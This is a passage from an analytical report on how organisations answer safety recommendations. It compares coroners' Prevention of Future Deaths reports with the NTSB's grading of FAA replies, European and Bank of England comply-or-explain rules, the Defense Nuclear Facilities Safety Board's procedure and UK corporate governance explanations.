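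Organisations tended to send generic replies that did not address the coroner's specific concerns. This is easier to do because most PFD reports contain more than one concern. Anis and colleagues counted 335 concerns in 113 reports, and Dernie and colleagues counted 666 in 219, about three per report in each case. The regulations do not expressly require a separate answer to each concern, so a recipient can write at length about the easiest one and leave the others unanswered.

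Recipients also tended to answer by citing policies they already had, even though those policies had not prevented the death. That is sometimes the right answer, for instance if the organisation introduced the policy after the death, but more often it does not address the coroner's concern. In the anticoagulant study, existing guidance for health professionals covered almost all of the concerns coroners raised. Mitu and colleagues found that failure to follow existing procedures was a recurring theme in mental health reports. If staff did not follow a sound policy, the coroner needs to know why they did not and how the organisation will find out if it happens again.

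The third tendency was to shift blame to other organisations. This is the hardest of the three to judge from the letter alone, because the recipient may be right, as Google may have been in its reply about Leo Barber. Such a reply is still useful if it identifies who can remove the danger, because someone can then write to them. But if every recipient of the same report points to another, they have all complied with the law without anyone removing the danger.

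These findings have limits. Baker's team looked for recurring themes, a method that can show how replies go wrong but is poorly suited to estimating how many do. The team could study only the replies it had, and organisations that sent none may behave differently. Mental health deaths also tend to involve several agencies, such as a hospital, a council and the police, so there are more organisations to blame than after an accident in a factory, for example.

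A 2016 study by Sutherland, Kemp and Studdert in Victoria found that recipients generally replied promptly and had a senior person sign the reply, but more than half of the replies were unclear about action. Promptness and seniority are easy to check, but judging Victoria's response duty by them alone would have made it look much more effective than it was.

Recipients in Victoria arguably had less excuse for vague replies because they were answering recommendations, not just statements of concern. Replies in England and Wales might therefore be even vaguer, but nobody has applied the Victorian measures to a comparable sample of PFD replies, and differences in the kinds of death and organisation would complicate the comparison.

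### Penalties for silence

The simplest way to strengthen the duty would be to fine recipients who do not reply. Naming them works only if they care about their reputation. Clyde & Co warn that without a penalty there could be a two-tier system, in which organisations that care about their reputation reply and others ignore the coroner with impunity.

Clyde & Co conclude that substantial reform may not be warranted, because only about 2% of the reports from 2024 still lacked a reply. That is a reasonable argument against penalising recipients who don't reply, but it only weakly supports Clyde & Co's suggestion that the system is "broadly effective", because a generic letter counts as a reply.

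A fine has other drawbacks. Most entries on the list name public bodies, so a fine would often move money from one part of the state to another. Someone other than the coroner would also have to impose it. Most importantly, the easiest way to avoid a fine for silence is to send a bad reply. An organisation that replied only to avoid a fine would have little reason to write anything useful, and its lawyers might well advise it to commit to as little as possible.

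Some recipients already face indirect penalties. Lyp and Minchin warn healthcare organisations that an entry on the list may attract the attention of the Care Quality Commission, which inspects them. A doctor who ignores a PFD report might also have to answer to the General Medical Council, which requires doctors to cooperate with formal inquiries. This has an advantage over a fine, because a regulator can investigate the danger as well as the failure to reply. However, it does not help when a recipient has no regulator or the regulator is not paying attention.

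Telling families about a missing reply may also put pressure on the recipient. Clyde & Co point out that this can do harm, because an inquest is supposed to give a family some closure and the letter reopens the matter.

### A national body to follow up promises

INQUEST, a charity that supports families after deaths involving the state, wants a National Oversight Mechanism to follow up the outcomes of inquests and public inquiries. In a January briefing, INQUEST (2026) argued that recommendations should lead to "real learning, accountability and systemic change". The briefing backed amendments to the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 football stadium disaster that killed 97 people. One amendment, New Clause 5, called only for a review of the merits of establishing such a mechanism.

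Before ministers introduced the Bill, PoliticsHome reported that the Ministry of Justice, the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office were already discussing how to make sure that public inquiries' recommendations led to action. The options included creating a dedicated parliamentary committee and giving an individual an audit role. The government was apparently wary of creating another regulator while it was trying to cut bureaucracy. The talks concerned public inquiries, which are far rarer than inquests, so even a successful scheme might not cover PFD reports.

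The Bill's main purpose is to require public officials to tell the truth during inquiries and investigations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Hillsborough Law to progress in next parliamentary session*. That could help coroners discover dangers, but it would not make anyone keep a promise. The Labour MP Andy Slaughter complained in the Commons that an otherwise excellent Bill lacked an oversight mechanism, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*. When peers raised the same omission in November 2025, the minister accepted that there was a recurring problem after inquiries, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hillsborough Law Debate* (2025).

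In April 2026 the government agreed to carry the Bill over into the next parliamentary session. The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in July that the Bill had passed the Commons after a delay. In June, Mitu and colleagues called for mandatory monitoring of whether organisations make changes after a PFD report.

The independent body that Cowan proposed would have to decide which remedies addressed a coroner's concern. A national body could avoid this by checking only whether recipients had done what they promised. If a hospital said it would retrain its staff by March, an official could write in April to ask whether it had. The official would have to track deadlines and chase replies, but would not have to judge whether retraining was the best remedy.

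The anticoagulant and opioid studies both found about 1.6 recipients per report. At that rate, the 654 reports of 2025 required roughly 1,050 replies, many of which would contain no promises that needed following up. A small office could handle this work, although following up on promises that run for several years would gradually add to it.

Vague replies are a more serious problem, because an official cannot follow up a promise that the recipient never made. Checking might even make replies vaguer, since an organisation that expects to be asked about a deadline has a reason to leave it out. The body would therefore also have to send back replies with no timetable, or at least state publicly that they had none.

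Following up promises would still do little for organisations that never received the report. Anis and colleagues found that coroners sent most of their anticoagulant reports to local bodies, even when the concern was nationally relevant. A hospital elsewhere with the same problem had no duty to read or answer the report. In October, Roberts (2026) raised the equivalent problem for universities in *Publication alone can't guarantee wider learning from student deaths*, asking who makes sure that the lessons spread when a student dies. A national body could also help spread lessons by grouping similar concerns and putting them to a ministry or a national regulator. It would then need people who understand hospitals and universities, and would more closely resemble the new regulator that ministers were reluctant to create.

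## How transport safety recommendations are answered, graded and closed

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Like a coroner in England and Wales, it cannot order anyone to remove a danger. *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, its guide for recipients, says the Board "can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment". A coroner may not propose a remedy or send a reminder, but the Board does both. It recommends a specific action, publishes a grade for the reply, and keeps the recommendation open, often for years, until the recipient has acted or the Board gives up.

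Most of the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation recommendations go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the part of the Department of Transportation that writes the safety rules for American aviation. In practice, the system is mostly one federal agency asking another to regulate.

### What the Secretary of Transportation must answer

Section 1135 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49* gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to send a formal written response to each recommendation from the Board. The duty goes back to an Act of 1975. The Secretary must give one of three answers:

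- adopt the complete recommendation, with a proposed timetable;
- adopt part of it, with a timetable for that part and detailed reasons for refusing the rest; or
- refuse it, with detailed reasons.

This rule is stricter than the one for PFD reports because the Secretary must answer each recommendation separately. A Secretary who accepts only part of a recommendation must give reasons for rejecting the rest. The Secretary may not answer that a recommendation is still being evaluated.

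The Board must publish each recommendation and each response. Until 2024, it only had to make copies available at a reasonable cost. Congress then passed an Act requiring a free online database. The Act also repealed a separate requirement for the Secretary to send Congress yearly reports on regulatory status.

The Secretary must still send Congress and the Board another annual report, on recommendations about airlines. It covers every recommendation that the Secretary plans to adopt but has not finished adopting, and every one refused in the past year. It must also explain any missed dates in earlier timetables. The Secretary therefore has to account for unfinished promises, which no rule requires of a hospital or ministry that answers a coroner. The report does not cover air taxis, railways or roads. For a few road and rail subjects, such as level crossings, a temporary rule that Congress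 passed in 2003 required the Board to notify two congressional committees if the Secretary's progress report was more than 30 days late.

Under section 1135, only the Secretary must respond to the Board's recommendations, though the Board also sends them to companies, trade unions, the states and the Army. The Board asks every recipient to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, but companies, including makers of automated driving systems, do not violate section 1135 if they ignore the request.

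Some companies act on recommendations anyway. In September 2022 a de Havilland floatplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people on board. Part of the mechanism that controls the aircraft's pitch had come apart, and a small lock ring was missing. The NTSB made three recommendations to the manufacturer, which rewrote its maintenance manual and warned operators about unapproved seals that made the part harder to assemble. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* records that the agency closed all three in April 2026. The NTSB chose this case to advertise its successes, so it is hardly typical, but it shows that some recommendations need only the manufacturer's cooperation. Recommendations to the FAA often need a new federal regulation.

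### One recommendation from issue to closure

In July 2017 an Air Canada airliner approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four other airliners were standing. It came down to about 100 feet before the crew climbed away. Investigators could not hear what the pilots had said to each other because the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours, and it had recorded over the conversation by the time the airline realised how serious the incident was.

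In October 2018 the Board asked the FAA to require recorders that keep 25 hours of sound, both on newly built aircraft (A-18-30) and, by January 2024, on many existing aircraft (A-18-31). Both recommendations would have started with the grade "Open, Await Response", which every recommendation receives automatically. After a reply arrives, the Board's staff evaluate it and the Board's members approve the grade.

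By January 2024 the NTSB had graded both recommendations "Open, Unacceptable Response", even though the FAA had proposed a rule for new aircraft the month before. The NTSB (2024) said in its comments on the proposal that a final rule would probably satisfy A-18-30. It also listed 14 investigations since 2018 in which investigators had lost cockpit sound in the same way, including one into an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 that had suddenly lost cabin pressure earlier in January.

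The agencies disagreed about refitting the existing fleet. The FAA thought it too expensive and put the number of aircraft at 29,561. The Board estimated about 13,500, because its recommendation covered only aircraft that must also carry a flight data recorder. It added that airlines could swap the units during routine maintenance, and quoted the FAA's remark that the swap was not very difficult. The Board could make this argument only because the FAA had put its figures in writing, though it did not win.

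In May 2024 Congress required 25-hour recorders on airliners built from May 2025 onwards. The FAA published its own rule, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), on 2 February 2026. It also covers smaller aircraft, and the FAA put the extra cost at no more than about $5,209 per recorder. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* now lists A-18-30 as closed as acceptable. This took more than seven years, although the change costs little and international standards already required it on large new airliners from 2021. The FAA's rule does not cover existing aircraft. In 2024 the Board replaced A-18-31 with a new recommendation, A-24-9, that is much the same.

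The grades below come from the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Database*.

| Status grade | When the Board uses it |
|---|---|
| Open, Await Response | It has issued the recommendation and has no reply yet |
| Open, Response Received | A reply has arrived, but the Board's members have not approved the staff's evaluation |
| Open, Acceptable Response | The recipient plans to do what the Board asked |
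| Open, Acceptable Alternate Response | The recipient plans something else that would meet the same objective |
| Open, Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or is too slow, and the Board wants it to think again |
| Closed, Acceptable Action | The recipient has done what the Board asked |
| Closed, Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient has done something else that meets the objective |
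| Closed, Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient has done more than the Board asked |
| Closed, Unacceptable Action | The recipient disagrees and the Board sees no point in further correspondence, or the recipient has missed the time goals |
| Closed, Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The recipient never replied |
| Closed, Reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the Board that it was wrong, had complied before the Board wrote, or was the wrong recipient |
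| Closed, No Longer Applicable | Events have removed the reason for the recommendation |
| Closed, Superseded | A newer recommendation includes what this one asked for; the Board may add whether the action so far was acceptable |

The "Reconsidered" grade is useful because it separates recommendations whose recipients had already done what the Board asks from those that count as accepted. Nobody sorts replies to PFD reports in this way. However, the Board's method identifies only action taken before the recommendation was issued. Congress required many of the new recorders while A-18-30 was open, but the grade "Closed, Acceptable Action" does not show this. The FAA had proposed its rule five months before Congress acted, so the recommendation probably had some influence, but the grade does not show how much.

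The grades also involve judgement and sometimes diplomacy. The NTSB once asked the FAA to require ten minutes of emergency power for the voice recorders on existing airliners, but the FAA agreed to require it only on new ones. In 2008 the NTSB acknowledged that a rule for existing aircraft might have delayed approval of the whole regulation, and closed the recommendation, grading the FAA's action an acceptable alternative. In A-18-30 and A-18-31, the NTSB made separate recommendations for new and existing aircraft, so a similar compromise counted as one success and one continuing dispute.

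### What continues after the first letter

The Board can follow up on its recommendations in ways the Lakanal House coroner could not. It expects an update on every open recommendation at least once a year, tells the recipient what it thinks of each reply, and can ask the recipient to reconsider.

The argument over a system called ADS-B shows the difference. ADS-B Out, which aircraft must generally carry in busy American airspace, broadcasts an aircraft's position. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them. The Board has argued since 2008 that ADS-B In should be compulsory. In 2021, after two sightseeing aircraft had collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, it asked the FAA to require both systems, with traffic alerts, on air taxis and similar commercial flights.

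According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the FAA first agreed that such systems contribute to safety but preferred to encourage operators to install them voluntarily. If the FAA had been required to reply only once, its response would have looked fairly positive. In 2022 the Board replied that voluntary encouragement was not enough. Almost a year and a half later, the FAA wrote that its existing requirements were adequate and that it would "not pursue any additional ADS-B requirements at this time". It repeated the refusal in 2024.

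The Board's persistence turned a friendly but evasive answer into a plain, public refusal. This improved accountability, but it did not get the equipment installed in any cockpit. When a recipient refuses to act, the Board can only repeat the recommendation after the next accident, appeal to Congress, or close the file as unacceptable.

The Board can repeat a recommendation for years. In 2016, after a charter jet crashed in Akron, Ohio, it asked the FAA to require flight data recorders and monitoring on all charter and air taxi flights. It has since repeated this recommendation five times. *Up in the Air* (Featherston, Sterman and colleagues), an investigation by InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center at Indiana University, found that at least 19 people had died in the later accidents that led the Board to repeat it. They include the basketball player Kobe Bryant, who died with eight others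 in a helicopter crash in 2020. A recorder does not itself prevent a crash, so nobody can say that these people would have lived if the FAA had agreed.

The FAA has a serious defence. Randy Babbitt, who ran it from 2009 to 2011, told Featherston and colleagues that the agency must show that the benefits of a major rule justify the costs, while the Board does not have to. Featherston and colleagues found references to cost-benefit analysis in the correspondence on at least 29 recommendations with unacceptable grades. The Board also grades replies to its own recommendations, so an "unacceptable" grade means that the FAA has failed to satisfy the Board, not that an independent reviewer has found the FAA wrong.

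Still, an assessor with a stake in the outcome is better than none, as long as readers can see both sides of the argument. They can, because the letters are public. The "Reconsidered" grade also gives the Board an honourable way to back down.

### What the acceptance rates count

The Board long quoted a success rate of about 82%. In a mid-2000s news item, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, AVweb reported the rate as "almost 82 percent" but did not specify whether that was a share of all recommendations or only of those the Board had closed. The Board had by then issued more than 12,100 recommendations since 1967, of which 989 were still open.

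An issuer's acceptance rate can depend much on whether open recommendations are counted. Suppose an issuer has made 100 recommendations. Recipients have carried out 60, the issuer has closed 15 as unacceptable, and 25 are still open. The acceptance rate is 80% (60 out of 75) among closed recommendations and 60% among all recommendations.

Suppose that recipients have flatly refused 10 of the 25 open recommendations, but the issuer is keeping them open in the hope that some recipients will change their minds. If it closed these 10 as unacceptable, the rate among closed recommendations would fall to 60 out of 85, or 71%, even though no recipient had changed its behaviour. An issuer that keeps refused recommendations open will therefore report a higher rate than one that closes them.

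If the 82% referred to closed recommendations, about 9,100 of the 11,100 closed were successes. Those successes made up 75% of all the recommendations the Board had issued. The 75% figure is a little unfair to recipients because some of the open recommendations were new. It would be fairer to take all the recommendations from one year and report their outcomes five or ten years later.

The Board's figures for 2025 are even harder to turn into a rate. It issued 131 recommendations, closed 67 as acceptable and closed 9 as unacceptable. Acceptable closures were 88% of the 76 closures, but most of the closed recommendations were probably several years old, since closure usually takes that long. Dividing 67 by 131 would be meaningless, both because of this delay and because the Board counts a new recommendation once, however many recipients it has, but counts closures separately for each recipient.

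The record looks worse for the FAA alone. In an analysis published after the January 2025 collision near Washington, Featherston and colleagues counted 1,752 aviation recommendations since 2000, of which 1,396 went to the FAA. The Board had closed nearly 25% of the FAA recommendations as unacceptable or replaced them with new ones after a later crash. Another 187 were open. About a third of those were graded "Open, Unacceptable Response", and 15 had been outstanding for more than ten years.

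By these figures, a little over 60% of the FAA's recommendations had other outcomes, including those that the Board reconsidered or that events overtook. Excluding open recommendations raises the share to a little over 70%. Both shares are well below the older figure of 82%, but the comparison is rough because the older figure covers every recipient and every form of transport. Featherston and colleagues also group superseded recommendations with refusals, although some recipients may have made acceptable progress on a recommendation before the Board replaced it.

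### The recommendations after the Reagan National collision

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. At one point the helicopter's route passed 75 feet below the path of landing aircraft. The NTSB found that the causes of the accident included the FAA's placement of that route and its failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision there.

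The Board adopted its final report, which contained 50 recommendations, in January 2026. In letters dated 17 February, the NTSB (2026) addressed 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army, and asked for replies within 90 days. In Recommendation A-26-31, it asked the FAA to require ADS-B In, with an audible alert, on all aircraft flying where ADS-B Out is compulsory. Board chair Jennifer Homendy has said that the system could have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

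The FAA's replies appeared on 18 May, the last day of the 90-day period. The Air Current found many of them vague. On several recommendations, the FAA wrote that it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" the matter, without saying whether or when it would do what the Board had asked. If section 1135 applies to these replies, they do not comply with it, because they contain neither a decision nor a timetable. The section mentions only the Secretary, but it would have little effect in aviation if the Secretary could avoid it by leaving the reply to the FAA. The FAA promised to update the Board on all the recommendations by 31 May 2027.

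The Army answered more clearly. It agreed with seven of the eight recommendations addressed to it, or at least with their intent, and disagreed with one about how it organises its safety staff.

The FAA's replies were vague, but according to FAA (2026) it had cut hourly arrivals at the airport from 36 to 26, later raising them to 30, and had restricted helicopters nearby. It had also stopped controllers at busy airports across the country from relying on pilots to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart by sight. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's head, told a Senate subcommittee on 19 May that this last measure was better than the new charts the Board wanted. He called the FAA's approach "an alternative means of compliance" and accepted that the Board would decide whether it was good enough. AIN's *FAA Progresses on NTSB Recs in Midair Investigation, but Much To Do* (2026) reports that Bedford counted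 35 recommendations, with several completed and 19 in progress. The extra two are probably urgent recommendations from March 2025. A senator replied that the Board had so far signed off on only two of the FAA's actions.

In September the Board graded 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable, according to Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*. In one of the 11, about ADS-B In, the FAA had written in May that it would "initiate rulemaking to address equipage and other operating requirements". But the Board pointed out that the FAA had not agreed to make the system compulsory, or indicated whether it intended to write a rule that would.

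Bedford had said in July that the FAA could go ahead without Congress but would prefer its direction. This is partly reasonable, since a rule that conflicts with a new law is wasted work. But Congress has been slow too. The Senate passed a bill in December 2025 that fell one vote short in the House, and the House passed a different one in April by 396 votes to 10. In July, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps behind the accident.

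On 17 November two leading senators announced an agreement to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*). The rules for military aircraft were still in dispute. Two days later Senator Jerry Moran, chair of the aviation subcommittee, said he would not be surprised if the bill slipped into 2027. At the time, 47 of the 50 recommendations remained open (Daleo, 2026, *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*).

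The count of 47 open recommendations is a poor measure of the FAA's attitude because it covers all the recipients, closure normally takes years, and a recommendation can be open even when the recipient is doing exactly what the Board wants. The 11 unacceptable grades are better evidence of resistance. They also gave Homendy and the victims' families specific findings to take to Congress, which they did the day after the grades were reported in the news. If the bill passes, the grades will have contributed to a remedy that the FAA had refused to impose for years, although the deaths of 67 people were surely the stronger argument for it.

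### Reply rules in international and European law

Many accidents involve an aircraft built in one country and flown by an airline from another, so investigators often send recommendations abroad. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention contains the accident investigation standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, and covers recommendations between states. A state that receives one has 90 days to tell the sender what preventive action it has taken or is considering, or why it will take none. It must also monitor its own progress. The sender must keep a record of replies, but Annex 13 does not require it to assess them. Many of the FAA's evasive answers of May 2026 would have met this standard, because a state may reply that action is "under consideration".

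Article 18 of the European Union's Regulation 996/2010 goes further. It applies to whoever receives a recommendation from a national investigator, including a manufacturer or an airline. The recipient has 90 days to describe the action it has taken or is considering and, where appropriate, the time it needs, or to explain why it will take no action. The investigator then has 60 days to tell the recipient whether the reply is adequate. An investigator who disagrees with a decision to take no action must explain why.

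American law does not impose this second step. Section 1135 regulates the Secretary's reply but sets no deadline for the Board to grade it. The FAA's replies on the Reagan National collision appeared on 18 May, and news of the grades came nearly four months later, about twice the European limit. The duty to justify a disagreement is also a sensible check on an issuer that judges replies to its own recommendations, since a recipient with a good reason for refusing should get an explanation along with a bad grade.

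The European assessment comes early, however, when the recipient may have only written a letter. Article 18 then requires recipients to monitor their own progress, but it does not require the investigator to reassess the reply. A manufacturer can therefore promise a new part, have its reply graded "adequate" and never fit the part, whereas the NTSB would keep the recommendation open until the manufacturer had fitted it.

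## How comply-or-explain duties make recipients justify a refusal

Under a comply-or-explain rule, the recipient is expected to do what the issuer asks unless it can give reasons that withstand scrutiny, which is usually public. A recipient with a good reason to refuse can state it, but one without must either comply or publish an embarrassing explanation.

The duty to answer PFD reports has similar wording, but a weak reason satisfies it. Comply or explain works as intended only if a weak reason counts as a failure to comply, so someone has to judge the reasons given. The NTSB does this by grading replies. In European financial regulation and American nuclear safety, the issuing body also judges the reasons, while British company law leaves this largely to shareholders. The Bank of England's version does not formally assign the task to anyone.

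### The European Systemic Risk Board

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. It can issue recommendations to EU institutions, member states and national financial authorities, but it cannot compel them to act. Its "act or explain" rule is based on Regulation 1092/2010, as amended.

Article 16 of the regulation requires each recommendation to include its own timeline, so there is no general deadline. Under Article 17, the recipient must tell the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission what it has done, and must "substantiate any inaction". The ESRB then decides whether the recipient has followed the recommendation or adequately justified not following it. If it has done neither, the ESRB informs the recipient, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant EU financial supervisors, under strict rules of confidentiality.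 When the recommendation itself is public, the Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present the decision, and the recipient can ask to take part in the discussion. That discussion is the most serious consequence a recipient can face under Article 17, which imposes no fine.

The ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2026) gives an example in a recommendation the ESRB made in 2019 about banks that operate abroad through branches. A branch can be very important to its host country, even though that country's authorities may know little about the parent bank. The ESRB asked 31 recipients, covering 30 European countries and the European Central Bank, to share information about such branches on request. It also asked the European Commission to remove any legal obstacles, and the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU supervisory body, to issue guidelines.

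Five assessors read the replies. At least two of them reviewed each one, and as a rule nobody graded their own country. They converted their grades into numbers:

| Grade | Score |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | 1 |
| Largely compliant | 0.75 |
| Partially compliant | 0.5 |
| Materially non-compliant | 0.25 |
| Non-compliant | 0 |
| Inaction, sufficiently explained | 1 |
| Inaction, insufficiently explained | 0 |

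Assessors therefore score well-justified inaction the same as full compliance, and poorly justified inaction the same as ignoring the recommendation. The EBA, for example, decided not to issue the guidelines, which were the main thing the ESRB had asked of it. It argued that authorities rarely exchanged this kind of information, that nobody had reported any obstacle, and that existing arrangements worked. The assessors agreed and gave it 1 for the guidelines, which carried 70% of the weight, and 0.75 for monitoring, which carried the other 30%. The total was 0.925, above the 0.90 needed for the top grade, "fully compliant".

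The ESRB graded 28 of the 31 national authorities "fully compliant" and the other three "sufficiently explained". Exchanging information carried two-thirds of the weight, but only four authorities earned their score on that part by acting. The other 27 explained why they had neither made nor received a request. So 24 of the 28 "fully compliant" authorities had exchanged nothing under that part of the recommendation, and earned full marks by explaining why and by having cooperation agreements in place. This is not necessarily evasion, since most authorities said that ordinary supervision already gave them what they needed, but it makes the count of 28 a very poor measure of follow-through.

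When the assessors started, eight of the 33 recipients, including the Commission and the EBA, had not replied, and the assessors had to chase them. They also compared the replies and found that some authorities reported sending information that the other country's authority did not mention receiving. When the assessors asked about these cases, they usually learned that the exchange had been for routine supervision of individual banks and did not count.

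Recipients with low provisional grades could send further explanations. All of them did, and every one got a better grade. Either the original replies had left out good reasons, or the assessors were lenient towards fellow officials. The report's complaint that many replies were incomplete gives some support to the first explanation, but the fact that every grade improved is some reason to suspect leniency.

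### The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee

The Financial Policy Committee looks for similar dangers in the British financial system. It can make recommendations to anyone, but section 9Q of the *Bank of England Act 1998* applies comply or explain only to two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, and only if the committee states that it is invoking the duty. There is no fixed deadline, but the regulator must then act "as soon as reasonably practicable" or tell the committee in writing how far it has not acted and why.

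The *Financial Services Act 2012*, which created the system, also imposes duties on the committee. It must publish its reasons for a recommendation to either regulator, with an estimate of the costs and benefits unless that is not reasonably practicable. It must also regularly review whether its recommendations should stand. A regulator that refuses a recommendation can therefore challenge the committee's estimate, whereas the NTSB does not have to give the FAA one.

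Any refusal must appear in the record of the committee's next meeting, which the Bank must publish within six weeks, unless the committee considers publication to be against the public interest. The Act does not require the committee to rule on whether the regulator's reasons are adequate. The committee can issue binding directions, but only on types of measure that the Treasury has approved in advance, normally with Parliament's consent. A regulator that gives weak reasons therefore risks a direction if the measure is of an approved type, but otherwise the only sanction is publication.

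The committee's mortgage recommendations are the best evidence of follow-through. In 2014 it recommended a limit on the share of new mortgages that are very large relative to the borrower's income, and a test of whether borrowers could afford higher interest rates. The IMF's *Select Issues in Systemic Risk Oversight and Macroprudential Policy* (2022) supports the committee's view that these measures had stopped lenders from loosening their standards. That effect on lending goes beyond a satisfactory written reply, but it is evidence about the measures more than about the duty to reply.

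The duty may also have little effect here, because the issuer and the recipients are so close. The heads of both regulators sit on the committee. On 27 June 2025 the committee recommended letting individual lenders exceed the limit on large mortgages as long as the total stayed within 15% of new loans (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 June 2025*, 2025). By 8 July the regulators had published a final policy on a related point, the size of lender that the limit covers (A&O Shearman, *UK regulators publish joint final policy on Loan to Income flow limit*, 2025). Regulators need more than eleven days to write a final policy, so they had evidently been working on the subject already. People who work together this closely will probably settle most disagreements before anyone has to publish a refusal.

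The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) lists two outstanding recommendations. One is the mortgage limit, a continuing policy. The other, from March 2023, would give the Pensions Regulator a remit to consider financial stability. Neither of the two regulators can change that remit, so section 9Q does not oblige anyone to explain why this has not happened after more than three years.

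### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees safety at the sites where the US Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons and handles the waste. Congress gave it no power to close a plant or order repairs through its recommendations, but wrote an unusually detailed procedure for answering them. The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the steps:

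1. The Board sends the Secretary of Energy a draft at least 30 days before the final version, so that the Secretary can comment.
2. It then publishes the final recommendation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites public comments.
3. Within 45 days of publication, or up to 90 if the Board allows it, the Secretary must accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and describe the planned action. The Secretary publishes this reply for comment too.
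4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the Board must either reaffirm the recommendation or revise it.
5. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasoning and send it to six congressional committees.
6. For whatever the Secretary accepts, the department owes the Board an implementation plan within 90 days of the final decision, and should complete the plan within a year. If it needs longer, the Secretary must tell Congress why and when it will finish.

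There are exceptions for classified information. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, the President decides instead of the Secretary. The Secretary can declare an accepted recommendation impracticable because of the budget or the needs of the weapons stockpile, but must report this to the President and Congress.

Step 4 does not let the Board overrule the Secretary, but it lets the Board make the Secretary refuse twice, and the second refusal has to address whatever the Board said about the first. A weak argument is therefore easier to expose than in a single exchange of letters. The Secretary must also say yes or no, which leaves less room for the "reviewing" and "evaluating" that the FAA offered in May 2026. In 2019, the Board demanded a formal answer after recommending fixes for safety defects at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, according to ExchangeMonitor's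 *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019).

Recent results are poor, mostly at step 6. In a letter to Congress dated 10 July 2026, DNFSB (2026) reported that the department had answered three of the Board's reporting requirements but had delivered none of the commitments due under its implementation plans for open safety recommendations. The department had accepted these recommendations, so it had no refusal to justify. The law requires the Secretary to explain delays to Congress but leaves Congress to decide what to do about them.

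The Board is also in a bad position to press the point. It should have five members, but according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says*, it was down to one, Patricia Lee, and had lost its quorum for the second time in its history. Lee signed the July letter, in which the Board complained that the department was restricting its access to information. A 2022 agreement between the two agencies was supposed to have settled that dispute, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026). This is the Board's account, but if it is right, the department is withholding the documents the Board would need to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

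### What British companies do with the choice

The best-studied comply-or-explain rule is in the UK Corporate Governance Code, which sets out how listed companies should run their boards, for example by having an independent chair. A company that departs from a provision must explain why in its annual report. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) maintains the Code and reviews a sample of reports each year, but shareholders are the main judges of these explanations. They can question the directors, vote against them or sell their shares.

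In an early study, *Corporate governance in the UK*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) examined how far 245 non-financial companies complied with the Combined Code, as the rules were then called, from 1998 to 2004, and how they explained any departures. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the Code often gave standard explanations. The researchers also found problems with monitoring and enforcement, as one would expect if shareholders were not reading closely. Arcot and colleagues had already asked, in the title of their 2005 discussion paper, whether the approach was working.

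The problem lasted well beyond the study. FM magazine's *UK FRC* reported that the FRC's 2023 review still found departures with no explanation. Some companies gave only the date by which they expected to comply. Others used stock wording that would fit almost any company, with too little detail to convince a reader that the departure was good for the business.

FRC (2025) reviewed the annual reports of 100 companies and found that those departing from the Code were increasingly giving clear and specific explanations. According to GRC Report's *Financial Reporting Council Review Points to More Transparent UK Governance Reporting*, 25 of the 100 had departed from a provision, and many described why their arrangement suited the company, what safeguards were in place and how long it would last. For example, a company that keeps its founder as chair might explain that the founder will stay for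 18 months while a new chief executive settles in, and that an independent director will lead the search for a successor. Investors can check whether the company does this, which they couldn't do if it wrote only that the board "believes this to be in shareholders' interests".

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The FRC (2026) acknowledged in March that companies, investors and their advisers had come to regard any departure from the Code with suspicion. As a result, companies declare full compliance even when another arrangement would serve them better, and their reports reveal little about how they run the business. This is compatible with the 2025 review's praise for the explanations of companies that still depart from the Code, because these may well be the companies most confident of their reasons. Companies with weaker reasons can avoid explaining themselves by declaring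 compliance. Rising compliance, which Arcot and colleagues also found, may therefore mean better governance or just more box-ticking.

### Does boilerplate satisfy the rule?

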